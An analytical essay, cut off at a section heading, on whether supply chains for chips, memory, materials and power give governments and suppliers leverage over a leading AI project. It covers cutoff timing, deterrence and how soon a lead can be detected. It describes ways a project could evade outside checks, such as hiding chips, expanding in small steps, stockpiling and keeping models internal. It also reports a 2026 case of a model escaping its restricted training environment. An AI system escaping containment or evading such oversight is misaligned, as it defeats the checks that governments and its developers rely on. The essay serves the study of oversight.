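# Whether physical dependence gives the rest of the world effective leverage over a leading AI project

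## What a leading AI project depends on, and who controls it

The most capable AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. No company or country makes everything such a data centre needs. A developer in California may have the best model and still rely on a Dutch machine-builder, a Taiwanese factory, Korean memory and the local power utility. This dependence supports the reassuring claim that no developer can pull far ahead of the rest of the world while the world supplies its chips and power, because the suppliers could stop.

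According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), AI companies have to keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive, so a company that loses access to them falls behind the frontier. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers dependence on other countries as an objection to its thesis. Its answer is that if trade stopped, every country's output might fall by a factor of three for a time, but the leader's share of the total would stay the same, and the leader could go on to outgrow the others. That answer assumes a leader with more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Still, it shows that dependence alone is not enough for leverage. It also matters which inputs a project needs, who controls them, and how soon losing them would hurt the project.

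The *leading AI project* is the company, state programme or AI system furthest ahead in AI capability, treated as one actor. *Outsiders* are all the suppliers, companies and governments outside the project that could withhold something it needs. The *host state* is the state where the project's main data centres are, and its government is also an outsider unless it runs the project. *Leverage* here means the ability to change what the project does by withholding a physical input or threatening to.

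Outsiders would want to prevent a leading project from gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 and, as quoted by Forethought, defined it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Takeoff* is the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some writers expect takeoff to happen suddenly in one project, and others expect it to be spread over many projects, which matters a good deal for outsiders' leverage.

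### From the lithography machine to the server

Making semiconductors can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). Most of those steps have several suppliers, but a few are chokepoints, stages controlled by so few actors that one or two of them can halt everything downstream.

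Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared market concentration across the stages of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500; American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Usage of frontier AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. Scores rise steeply further up the chain, so an AI project has many rivals but few suppliers.

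The dependence is strongest in lithography, the step that prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing them, and chipmakers use them for the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre generations of chips and everything newer. China is trying to build its own. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the startup Langdao Silex has shown a prototype light source and promises a commercial version in three to five years. But a light source is only one component, and experts doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Chinese companies make about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking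 tool roadmaps examined*), and China's EUV prototype has not yet produced a chip.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates about 90% of chips at the most advanced generations. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including older generations, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung was second at 5.9%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants needed to make AI chips at fewer than 20. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a lower figure, saying that most AI chips came from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which perhaps two or three plants support. The lower figure is becoming outdated, since newer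 AI chips from Google and AMD use the 3-nanometre process.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make almost all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. Samsung's recovery has brought the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration down to about 3,900, from the 4,174 that Akimitsu reports for 2025. This changes leverage less than it seems to, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and one government could still stop more than four-fifths of supply.

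Packaging joins processor and memory into a working unit. TSMC does about 90% of the kind that AI chips require, called CoWoS, which gives a concentration index of 8,100. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. If part of the logic supply vanished, AI firms could outbid the makers of phones and other electronics for what was left. They could not make up a shortage of memory or packaging this way, because they already use nearly all of it. Cutting off processors or packaging would not stop shipments immediately, because the processor leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before.

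The factories also depend on suppliers of materials. Five firms make 90% of silicon wafers, including the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. Japanese firms are also important suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, while Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply high-purity gases. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that China also controls about 79% of the production of germanium, which is used in the optical fibre that links AI servers.

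Such materials cost very little compared with the finished product, so Akimitsu concludes that a supplier who wants leverage has to refuse to sell, because raising the price would have almost no effect. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ percent. Doubling the price of a metal that makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost would therefore add only about 0.1%, but a chipmaker that cannot get the metal at all cannot make the chip. Akimitsu also finds that the concentration arises mostly in processing rather than in geology (China mines 78% of the world's graphite but processes 93%), so other countries could in principle reduce their dependence by building their own capacity. That would take years, since rare-earth mining projects outside China take about eight on average.

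Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the finished chips into servers, partly for American brands such as Dell. A data centre also needs switches, optical modules and cooling equipment, and Marciniak points out that a shortage of any of these can delay usable computing capacity even after the processors have arrived.

Writers on AI governance see the concentration of the chip supply chain as an opportunity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares the chain with nuclear technology, where each of the dual-use goods under international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip chain have only one. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to keep the chain concentrated because that makes it easier to monitor. But a supplier has less power than its market share suggests wherever the buyer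 holds stocks or can qualify a substitute. Suppliers also depend on one another. ASML needs specialised optics and lasers from its own suppliers, and TSMC needs ASML's lithography machines.

### Electricity

Akimitsu gives no index for electric power, because the limits are grid connections and permits rather than any firm's market share. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid.

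Local or national authorities decide on data centres' access to power and water. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match the maximum power they request. Denmark's government proposed in 2026 to replace first-come, first-served grid connections with a ranking that could put healthcare, defence and households ahead of large data centres. In 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because of its possible effect on an aquifer, and Google replaced the design with one that uses air cooling. Marciniak describes these cases to examine competition for scarce infrastructure. They are good evidence about who decides, but they all concern new sites, and in none of them did a government cut the power to a data centre already in operation.

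Foreign suppliers play a modest part in American electricity. Natural gas is the country's largest source of power, and domestic shale fields made it abundant. However, Goujon and colleagues list equipment for new generation and transmission among the things the United States lacks and could get from partners such as Japan and South Korea.

### Inputs that add capacity and inputs that keep it running

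*Installed compute* means the AI chips a project already has running, along with their servers, networks, cooling and power. At any moment, the project can use only the working chips that it can power and cool. New chips increase the number in working order, and spare parts and technicians slow the decline in that number as hardware fails. The electricity supply determines how many chips the project can power and cool.

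Losing some inputs, such as chip deliveries, stops an AI project from growing, while losing others, such as electricity, reduces the computing power it already has available. Suppose a project has a million working chips and receives 50,000 more every month. If outsiders stop the deliveries, it can still train and run AI systems on its million chips, minus any that break. If the utility halves its electricity, it can use only 500,000 chips that same day, and further deliveries would not help.

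Without maintenance, a chip factory could lose capacity it already has, but an AI project that buys from it would only see fewer new chips arrive, and only after a delay. Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance, and servicing and upgrading machines already sold brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in revenue in 2025. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing and supplying parts for certain tools in Chinese factories. Goujon and colleagues write that without this support, the tools risk degrading and eventually failing.

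The table uses the United States as the host state because it had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025, compared with 15% for China.

| Input | Who controls it | Host state or foreign supplier | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Foreign (Netherlands) | Adds capacity |
| Chip designs and design software | Nvidia and a few others; three firms have 74% of design software | Mostly host state | Adds capacity |
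| Fabrication of advanced logic | TSMC, about 90% | Foreign (Taiwan) | Adds capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Mostly foreign (South Korea) | Adds capacity |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Foreign (Taiwan) | Adds capacity |
| Wafers, photoresists, gases | Five firms for 90% of wafers; a few for the rest | Mostly foreign (Japan, Europe) | Adds capacity |
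| Gallium and germanium | China, about 99% and 79% | Foreign (China) | Adds capacity |
| Service and parts for chip factories | ASML, Tokyo Electron and American toolmakers | Both | Adds capacity, through the factories' output |
| Servers and network equipment | Taiwanese assemblers; American brands and network firms | Both | Adds capacity |
| New grid connections and power plants | Regulators and grid operators; equipment makers | Host state for permits, partly foreign for equipment | Adds capacity |
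| Electricity for running sites | Utilities, grid operators, regulators | Host state | Keeps capacity running |
| Cooling water | Local water authorities | Host state | Keeps capacity running |
| Spare parts for data centres | Makers of chips, servers and network equipment | Mostly foreign | Keeps capacity running |
| Data-centre technicians | The project and its contractors, on site | Host state | Keeps capacity running |

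### The fastest lever belongs to the host state

Nearly all the inputs that foreign suppliers control are used to add capacity. The exception is spare parts, which keep existing capacity running, but a shortage of them reduces capacity only as equipment breaks. The inputs whose loss would disrupt a project within hours or days (power, water and the people on site) are on the host state's territory and under its law. So the host state can shut a project down, while the rest of the world can stop its growth and wait for its equipment to wear out. A project with its own generators would be less exposed to the utility but hardly less exposed to the government, which could still send the police or close the gas pipeline.

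This matters most when the host state does not want to act. It may rely on the project for its own security or prosperity, or the project may be a state programme. In either case, the actor that outsiders are trying to restrain controls the quickest lever. Outsiders are left mainly with the supply of chips, but the United States has some hold over the suppliers, since the MATCH Act relies on American jurisdiction reaching Dutch and Japanese companies in their own countries.

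The rest of the world seems to have more leverage over a project hosted in China, and governments have already used several forms of it. US-led controls restrict China's access to advanced chipmaking tools and ban sales of high-bandwidth memory to it. TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres alone is more than 11 times the current 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's main producers of advanced logic chips. Electricity would not be an obstacle. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, or the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts after allowing for less efficient Chinese chips, which would still be enough to match American computing capacity. Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is their main handicap, but since 2023 their models have been only three to fourteen months behind the best American models, helped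 by smuggled chips, rented foreign computing and copying from American models.

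## The timing conditions a supply cutoff must meet

Most of what foreign suppliers can withhold only stops a project from growing, so a cutoff takes time to have an effect. Outsiders also need time before it begins. Someone has to notice that the project is pulling ahead, enough companies and governments have to agree to stop supplying it, and they then have to halt the shipments. A cutoff can succeed only if

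*time to notice + time to agree + time to act + time to bind < time to the deadline*

The *time to bind* is how long a cutoff takes to materially slow or stop the project. The deadline is decisive strategic advantage or the *self-sufficiency threshold*, whichever comes first. A project with a decisive strategic advantage can overpower anyone who refuses to supply it. Once a project passes the self-sufficiency threshold, a given cutoff no longer constrains it, perhaps because it can make the input itself or has found another supplier. This threshold differs between inputs, since a project may build its own power plant long before it can make its own chips.

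Nobody can say exactly when a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that no single level of AI capability confers it, because the advantage depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. Delaney adds that even a very advanced AI would struggle to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), thought an economically dominant AI firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's. If so, a project could be far ahead for some time before it was too late to stop it.

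Adding up the four times assumes that each step waits for the one before. In practice, governments could negotiate while evidence was still coming in, which would shorten the total. But all the times are uncertain, and some of the estimates would be wrong for the same reason. For example, a sudden jump in capability would bring the deadline closer and also give outsiders less warning.

### When the clock starts

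The time available for a cutoff is counted from when the project takes the step that would justify it, whether or not anyone outside has seen that step. The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, counts time in much the same way. It defines detection time as the time available to detect a step towards a bomb, for example from the diversion of the material until the end of the path to a bomb. It compares this with conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. It estimates conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

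According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. An inspector who only just met that standard might discover the diversion as the state finished the bomb's components. Governments would have a little longer, because conversion time doesn't include transport or assembly of the bomb, but the standard includes no time for their response. A supply cutoff needs much earlier detection, because three more steps must happen before the deadline.

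AI development has no single event like the removal of plutonium from a store, so outsiders have to choose what counts as the trigger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticises a proposal for states to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage. The proposal suggests fully automated AI research as one trigger. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and recommends watching advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres instead. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling gave a more general reason for choosing such triggers. A threat has to be tied to visible deeds, even if they are harmless in themselves, so it may have to penalise carrying weapons rather than using them.

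An early trigger gives outsiders more time and is easier to observe. But it also requires them to give up sales to a project that has done nothing dangerous yet, so they may use up some of the extra time in longer arguments about whether to act.

### One chain against two deadlines

Suppose outsiders take three months to notice, two to agree and one to act, and the shortage takes another six months to constrain the project. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The total is 12 months, which is well within an 18-month deadline but twice as long as a 6-month deadline allows.

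| Change to the chain | Total | 18-month deadline | 6-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months to spare | 6 months late |
| Better monitoring: notice in 1 month | 10 months | 8 months to spare | 4 months late |
| Agreement made in advance: 0 months to agree | 10 months | 8 months to spare | 4 months late |
| A lever that acts at once: 0 months to bind | 6 months | 12 months to spare | No time to spare, so it fails |
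| Agreement in advance and a lever that acts at once | 4 months | 14 months to spare | 2 months to spare |

With 18 months available, the cutoff is already fast enough, and the main danger is that one of the steps overruns. Noticing is the best step to shorten because it is the longest one before the cutoff itself, and outsiders cannot tell that it is overrunning when they do not know that the 18 months have begun. Taking nine months to notice instead of three would use up the whole margin.

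If outsiders have six months to act, a cutoff that takes six months to constrain the project will come too late, even with better monitoring and faster diplomacy. They need to cut off something whose loss would constrain the project sooner, such as electricity, and even then they have to save time on one of the other steps.

The range of plausible deadlines is much wider than this. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book on advanced AI, summarises his three speeds for takeoff to superintelligence as decades or centuries, months or years, and possibly just minutes. A 12-month chain would be quick enough in the slowest case but useless in the fastest, so shortening it matters most when the transition takes months or years.

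### How much the shortage has to hurt

A cutoff must start to constrain the project in time, and the shortage must be severe enough to slow, stop or reverse the project by an amount that matters to outsiders. Delaney counts a sabotage attack as effective if it delays AI development by at least six months, and the same test is useful for supply cutoffs.

Let *m* be the number of months left before the deadline when the cutoff starts to slow the project, and *f* the project's new speed as a fraction of its former speed. The remaining work takes *m/f* months instead of *m*, so the delay is *m*(1/*f* − 1). In the 18-month example, *m* is 6. Halving the project's speed delays it by six months, but slowing it by a tenth delays it by only about 20 days. If outsiders had responded three months sooner, *m* would be 9 and a 40% reduction in speed would be enough for a six-month delay, so a faster response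 can partly make up for a cutoff that slows the project less.

A chip cutoff can easily take effect in time and still delay the project very little. Suppose the project has a million working chips in month 12 of the 18, and deliveries of 50,000 a month stop then. Without the cutoff, it would have used an average of 1.15 million chips over the last six months, or 6.9 million chip-months. With only its million chips, it needs 6.9 months to do the same work, a delay of less than a month, even if progress is proportional to the number of chips. A project that was adding chips faster would lose more time, and one that could make up the difference with better software would lose less. If the host state instead halved the electricity supply in month 12, the same work would take 13.8 months, a delay of nearly eight months.

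Tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments, also suggest that slowing a project is much easier than stopping it. MIRI's essay reports that in these games the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both keep advancing at a reduced pace. The essay draws on a small sample of games, but in none of them did espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt development. MIRI doubts that a mere delay would deter a state that expected to dominate the world at the end of it.

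### How each side can change the terms

The project would respond while outsiders were still working through these steps. The strategist Fred Iklé examined a similar problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), where he argued that a state will risk detection unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his later warning that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

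Concealment delays detection. The IAEA's list of known concealment methods includes falsifying records, installing dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another site while inspectors visit. An AI project could under-report how many chips it has or spread a large training run over several sites.

Lobbying delays agreement on a cutoff, and so does moving in small steps. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares this to a child who is told not to go in the water and starts by dipping his bare feet in it. Delaney thinks a country could expand its data centres and training runs in the same way, so that its rivals never have a clear moment to act. Even after outsiders agreed on a cutoff, lawsuits and smuggling could delay or weaken it.

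Stockpiling lengthens the time to bind. If the project in the example bought another six months' supply of chips in advance, the chain would take 18 months and miss the longer deadline too. The project can also bring the deadline forward by accelerating. Schelling says the best defence against a threat is to carry out the forbidden act before anyone makes the threat. But stockpiling can undermine an attempt to act first, because suppliers may notice unusually large orders and learn of the project's plans sooner.

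Outsiders can cut off supplies sooner if they monitor the project and agree in advance who will stop supplying what, and after which event. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, including agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates. The same is probably true of an agreement on a cutoff. Delaney suggests preparing contingency plans in case leaders suddenly decide to halt a rival's project, which would also help them act faster.

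The host state has more control than other outsiders over how long a cutoff takes to bind. Foreign suppliers could still keep that time from growing by delivering in small lots, so that the project never holds more than a few weeks' stock. They would have to start well before they wanted to use the cutoff.

### Threatening a cutoff and using one

A cutoff that is carried out slows the project whatever its leaders believe. A threatened cutoff can influence them without interrupting any supplies, but only if they believe that it would constrain the project in time and do enough harm, and that outsiders would follow through. Leaders might give in to a threat that would have failed because they overestimate the project's dependence, or ignore an effective one because they wrongly think the project can manage alone.

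The second belief is hard to create because suppliers would lose money by carrying out the threat. Schelling's central point about such threats is that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out before or after the forbidden act. Before the act, the threatener would rather the threat worked, and once the act has happened, the threat has failed and carrying it out only adds to the damage. To be credible, the threatener must therefore change its own incentives or reveal ones the other side had not seen.

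Schelling describes several ways to do this. A government can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent who is rewarded for carrying out the threat and does not bear the cost. He adds that a negotiator who is legally barred from compromising can hold a firmer position than one who is free to compromise. For a chip cutoff, governments could pass laws under which export licences lapse automatically after a specified event. But any visible loophole weakens the threat, because the project will expect the suppliers to use it. The punishment need not hurt the project more than it hurts the suppliers, as Slantchev (2014) also notes in *National Security Strategy*.

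Reputation does less to make a threat credible here than in most disputes. Schelling notes that it works only if the parties will deal with each other again, so that a threatener who backed down would suffer for it later. If the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, there may be no later negotiations in which its suppliers would benefit from having stood firm.

A threat can also stop being credible before the deadline. In the 18-month example, outsiders need one month to act and the shortage takes six more to bind, so they must decide before month 11. After that, a cutoff would lose them sales without stopping the project in time. They have noticed and agreed by month 5, so the threat is credible for about six months. If the project can prolong negotiations until month 11, it has little more to fear from the threat. With a 6-month deadline, outsiders would have had to decide a month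 before the six months began.

Schelling distinguishes *deterrence*, which discourages someone from starting something, from *compellence*, which makes someone act or stop. Outsiders who warn a project not to begin a particular training run are trying to deter it. If the run is already under way, they have to compel the project to stop, which is harder. They need to set a deadline, because otherwise the project can keep putting off compliance. They usually have to begin the punishment to be believed, and they must be able to withstand the harm it does to them until it works. They also have to convince the project that supplies will resume if it complies, since otherwise it has no reason to.

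Delaney's estimates show how these uncertainties compound. He considers whether China, by threatening or attacking US AI projects, could stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it would then take action that caused at least six months' delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements about sabotage, which is riskier than refusing to sell chips, so they do not give the odds for a supply cutoff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the concern that governments may be too slow to develop the means of sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer doubts about states' foresight by arguing that national security establishments will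 be aware of the stakes.

One advantage of supply cutoffs over attacks is that outsiders can begin with a small step. Schelling recommends dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that the threatener can show on the first few occasions that it will follow through. Suppliers could cut deliveries by a tenth for each breach. He also gives an example of a complete cutoff that avoided a fight. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and France had announced that it would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the French withdrew after receiving the message.

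A threat of gradual pressure is more credible because gradual pressure is easier to start, but it takes time to work. A project eighteen months from its goal might face several rounds of reduced deliveries before the threat lost its force. If the project were six months away, outsiders would have to start with their most drastic measure, which the project has the most reason to doubt they would use.

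## How soon outsiders would notice a project pulling ahead

The 18-month example allowed three months for outsiders to notice that a project was pulling ahead. Whether that is realistic depends on how the project gets its lead. If it builds more data centres than its rivals, outsiders can watch the construction for a year or more. If it gets more out of the chips it already has, they may find out only when the developer chooses to tell them.

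### Signs that come with more hardware

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard case for watching hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Outsiders can detect it because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can exclude a buyer because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy code. Regulators can measure it and check what companies report. The argument still holds for chips, but it covers only the part of a lead that comes from having more of them.

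Chip suppliers are the first to know about an expansion. TSMC knows about a large order at least four months before the finished chips arrive. It may not know who will use them, because AI developers often rent chips from cloud companies, which place the orders themselves.

Construction is slower and more public. A developer needs land, permits and a grid connection, so local officials and the power utility learn of its plans early. According to GlobeSt (2026), the large sites that Epoch AI tracks go from construction to operation in anywhere from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

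Epoch AI runs the most detailed public tracking of these sites. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts find data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimate their power, chips and cost from the images, permits and company statements. They count the cooling units and fans outside a building, because the heat a data centre gives off indicates how much electricity it uses. TechSpot reports that these capacity estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn. Analysts can also learn little from images about which chips are inside. For one site, Epoch AI's figure of 110,000 Nvidia processors was based partly on Elon Musk's social media posts.

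Epoch AI's database started with 13 of the largest American sites. In November 2025 it covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted on Poliverso. Epoch AI has since extended it, and in November 2026 published a report on a Huawei data centre in China. Even partial coverage is useful, because a project that builds its way into the lead is likely to need some of the largest sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI is confident that the data include most of the record holders from 2024 to 2028, and forecasts that no site will be much larger than Musk's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A project could still escape notice by spreading its chips over many medium-sized sites. Experts can also disagree about well-known sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch AI lists Amazon's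 Indiana campus as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

Hiring and revenue are weaker signs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd calculated from public figures that the revenue of leading developers other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But revenue comes from released products, so a company that kept its best model to itself would earn nothing from it directly. Job advertisements are also becoming less informative, because AI agents now do some of the work. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would, in a hypothetical trade, have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

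Published results can reveal a model that no outsider has used. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that relied on an unreleased research version of Claude, so outsiders could infer that Anthropic had a stronger model than those in its products. But the company decided what to publish and when.

### A lead gained on the same chips

A project's capabilities depend roughly on its number of chips multiplied by how much its software gets out of each one. Suppose two projects each have a million chips and equally good software. Over a year, the first learns to do four times as much with each chip, and the second twice as much. The second would now need two million chips to match the first, yet satellite images still show two data centres of the same size. To gain the same lead through hardware, the first would have had to double its computing capacity, which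 would have taken a year or more of visible construction.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They noted that better algorithms improve capabilities without more investment, and that researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as much data and computing power as was already available.

Measuring a data centre's electricity use would not help much, because a developer can change what its chips are doing without changing how many are running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives an example. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But researchers gave other models 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the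 drop, so the total for the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. An observer with a perfect meter on those chips would have missed this major change in the company's research, and would probably also miss a switch from ordinary work to a dangerous training run.

Outsiders cannot see the results of better software in models that have not been released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources also described a debate about whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. If the companies did that, outsiders would lose their best evidence about software, which comes from testing released models.

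An unreleased model may be only a modest advance. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported on an Anthropic risk report that mentioned a "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release but staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the previous jump between generations. Mills's sources did not say how large the gap between internal and public models was, so outsiders still cannot tell how many months of progress that gap represents.

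Automated research is even harder to observe, because it happens on the developer's own computers and the evidence is in its internal records. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may come from better choices. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

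Outsiders should worry most about a lead in algorithms, because it can grow without a new building for them to notice. Better agents can find better algorithms, which make the next agents better still.

### How late the public learned in 2026

Developers disclosed enough in 2026 to measure some of the delays.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds evidence that Astra may have critical hacking abilities | 7 August | By 10 August | About 3 days |
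| A model escapes OpenAI's restricted training environment, and OpenAI pauses training | 20 September | By 27 September | About a week |
| An Anthropic model finds an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem | 16 October | After 26 October | More than 10 days |
| OpenAI's research agents do three times as much work, in hours, as its human researchers | Mid-August | 6 September | About 3 weeks |
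| OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | October | 18 November | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Anthropic's models plausibly pass an early-warning threshold for automated research | By 15 July | 5 November | At least 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's progress on benchmarks speeds up | From about October 2025 | Outside measurement on 5 November 2026 | About a year |

News of incidents came out fastest. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) appeared three days after OpenAI's internal finding, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) appeared a week after the escape. But the first news left a lot out. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not give a fuller account of its new training safeguards until 23 October.

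A software discovery can stay private for longer, even when the developer wants credit for it. Most computer scientists thought 3-SAT would always take exponential time to solve. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October. Anthropic published only after OpenAI released a similar result on 26 October, which The New York Times covered in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

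Figures on automated research took longer to become public. OpenAI reported in September that its agents' total working time had overtaken that of its human researchers some time after the start of June. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up report from November, gave the 23% success rate for March alongside October's figure, so the March figure was more than seven months old when it appeared.

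The figures for the two longest delays come from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. The year-long delay in the last row was partly unavoidable, because a change in the rate of progress shows up only after several new models. Even Anthropic could not have been sure of it in October 2025. The public also had partial evidence before METR reported, including Anthropic's statement in August that AI was making its research significantly faster.

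Three months is therefore more than enough time for outsiders to notice an incident, but too little for them to notice a gradual acceleration. With a six-month deadline, a delay of 16 weeks would use up more than half the time available. A secretive project's delays would probably be longer than these, since we can measure a delay only after somebody discloses the event. OpenAI and Anthropic publish partly because they want customers, investors and a public debate about AI. A project that meant to overpower its rivals would have much less reason to publish.

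### What developers must disclose

The law that bears most directly on internal models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a sudden improvement in capability does not count as an incident. If a developer began using a much stronger model just after sending its summary, it could wait about three months before telling the state anything.

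New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents, but it does not take effect until January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. Leading developers passed that level years ago, so a notification reveals little about who is ahead. The EU law mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, which leaves out most models that an American developer uses only internally. None of the three laws requires a developer to report a better algorithm.

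California exempts the summaries and incident reports from its public records law. It can pass them to the federal government, but a chipmaker in Taiwan or a toolmaker in the Netherlands has no right to see them. Washington also has other sources. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described its involvement in decisions about who could use new models. So the host government, which can apply pressure fastest, is also likely to get the earliest information. Foreign suppliers would depend on what it chose to share, and it might share nothing if it wanted the project to succeed.

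### Spies, staff and inspectors

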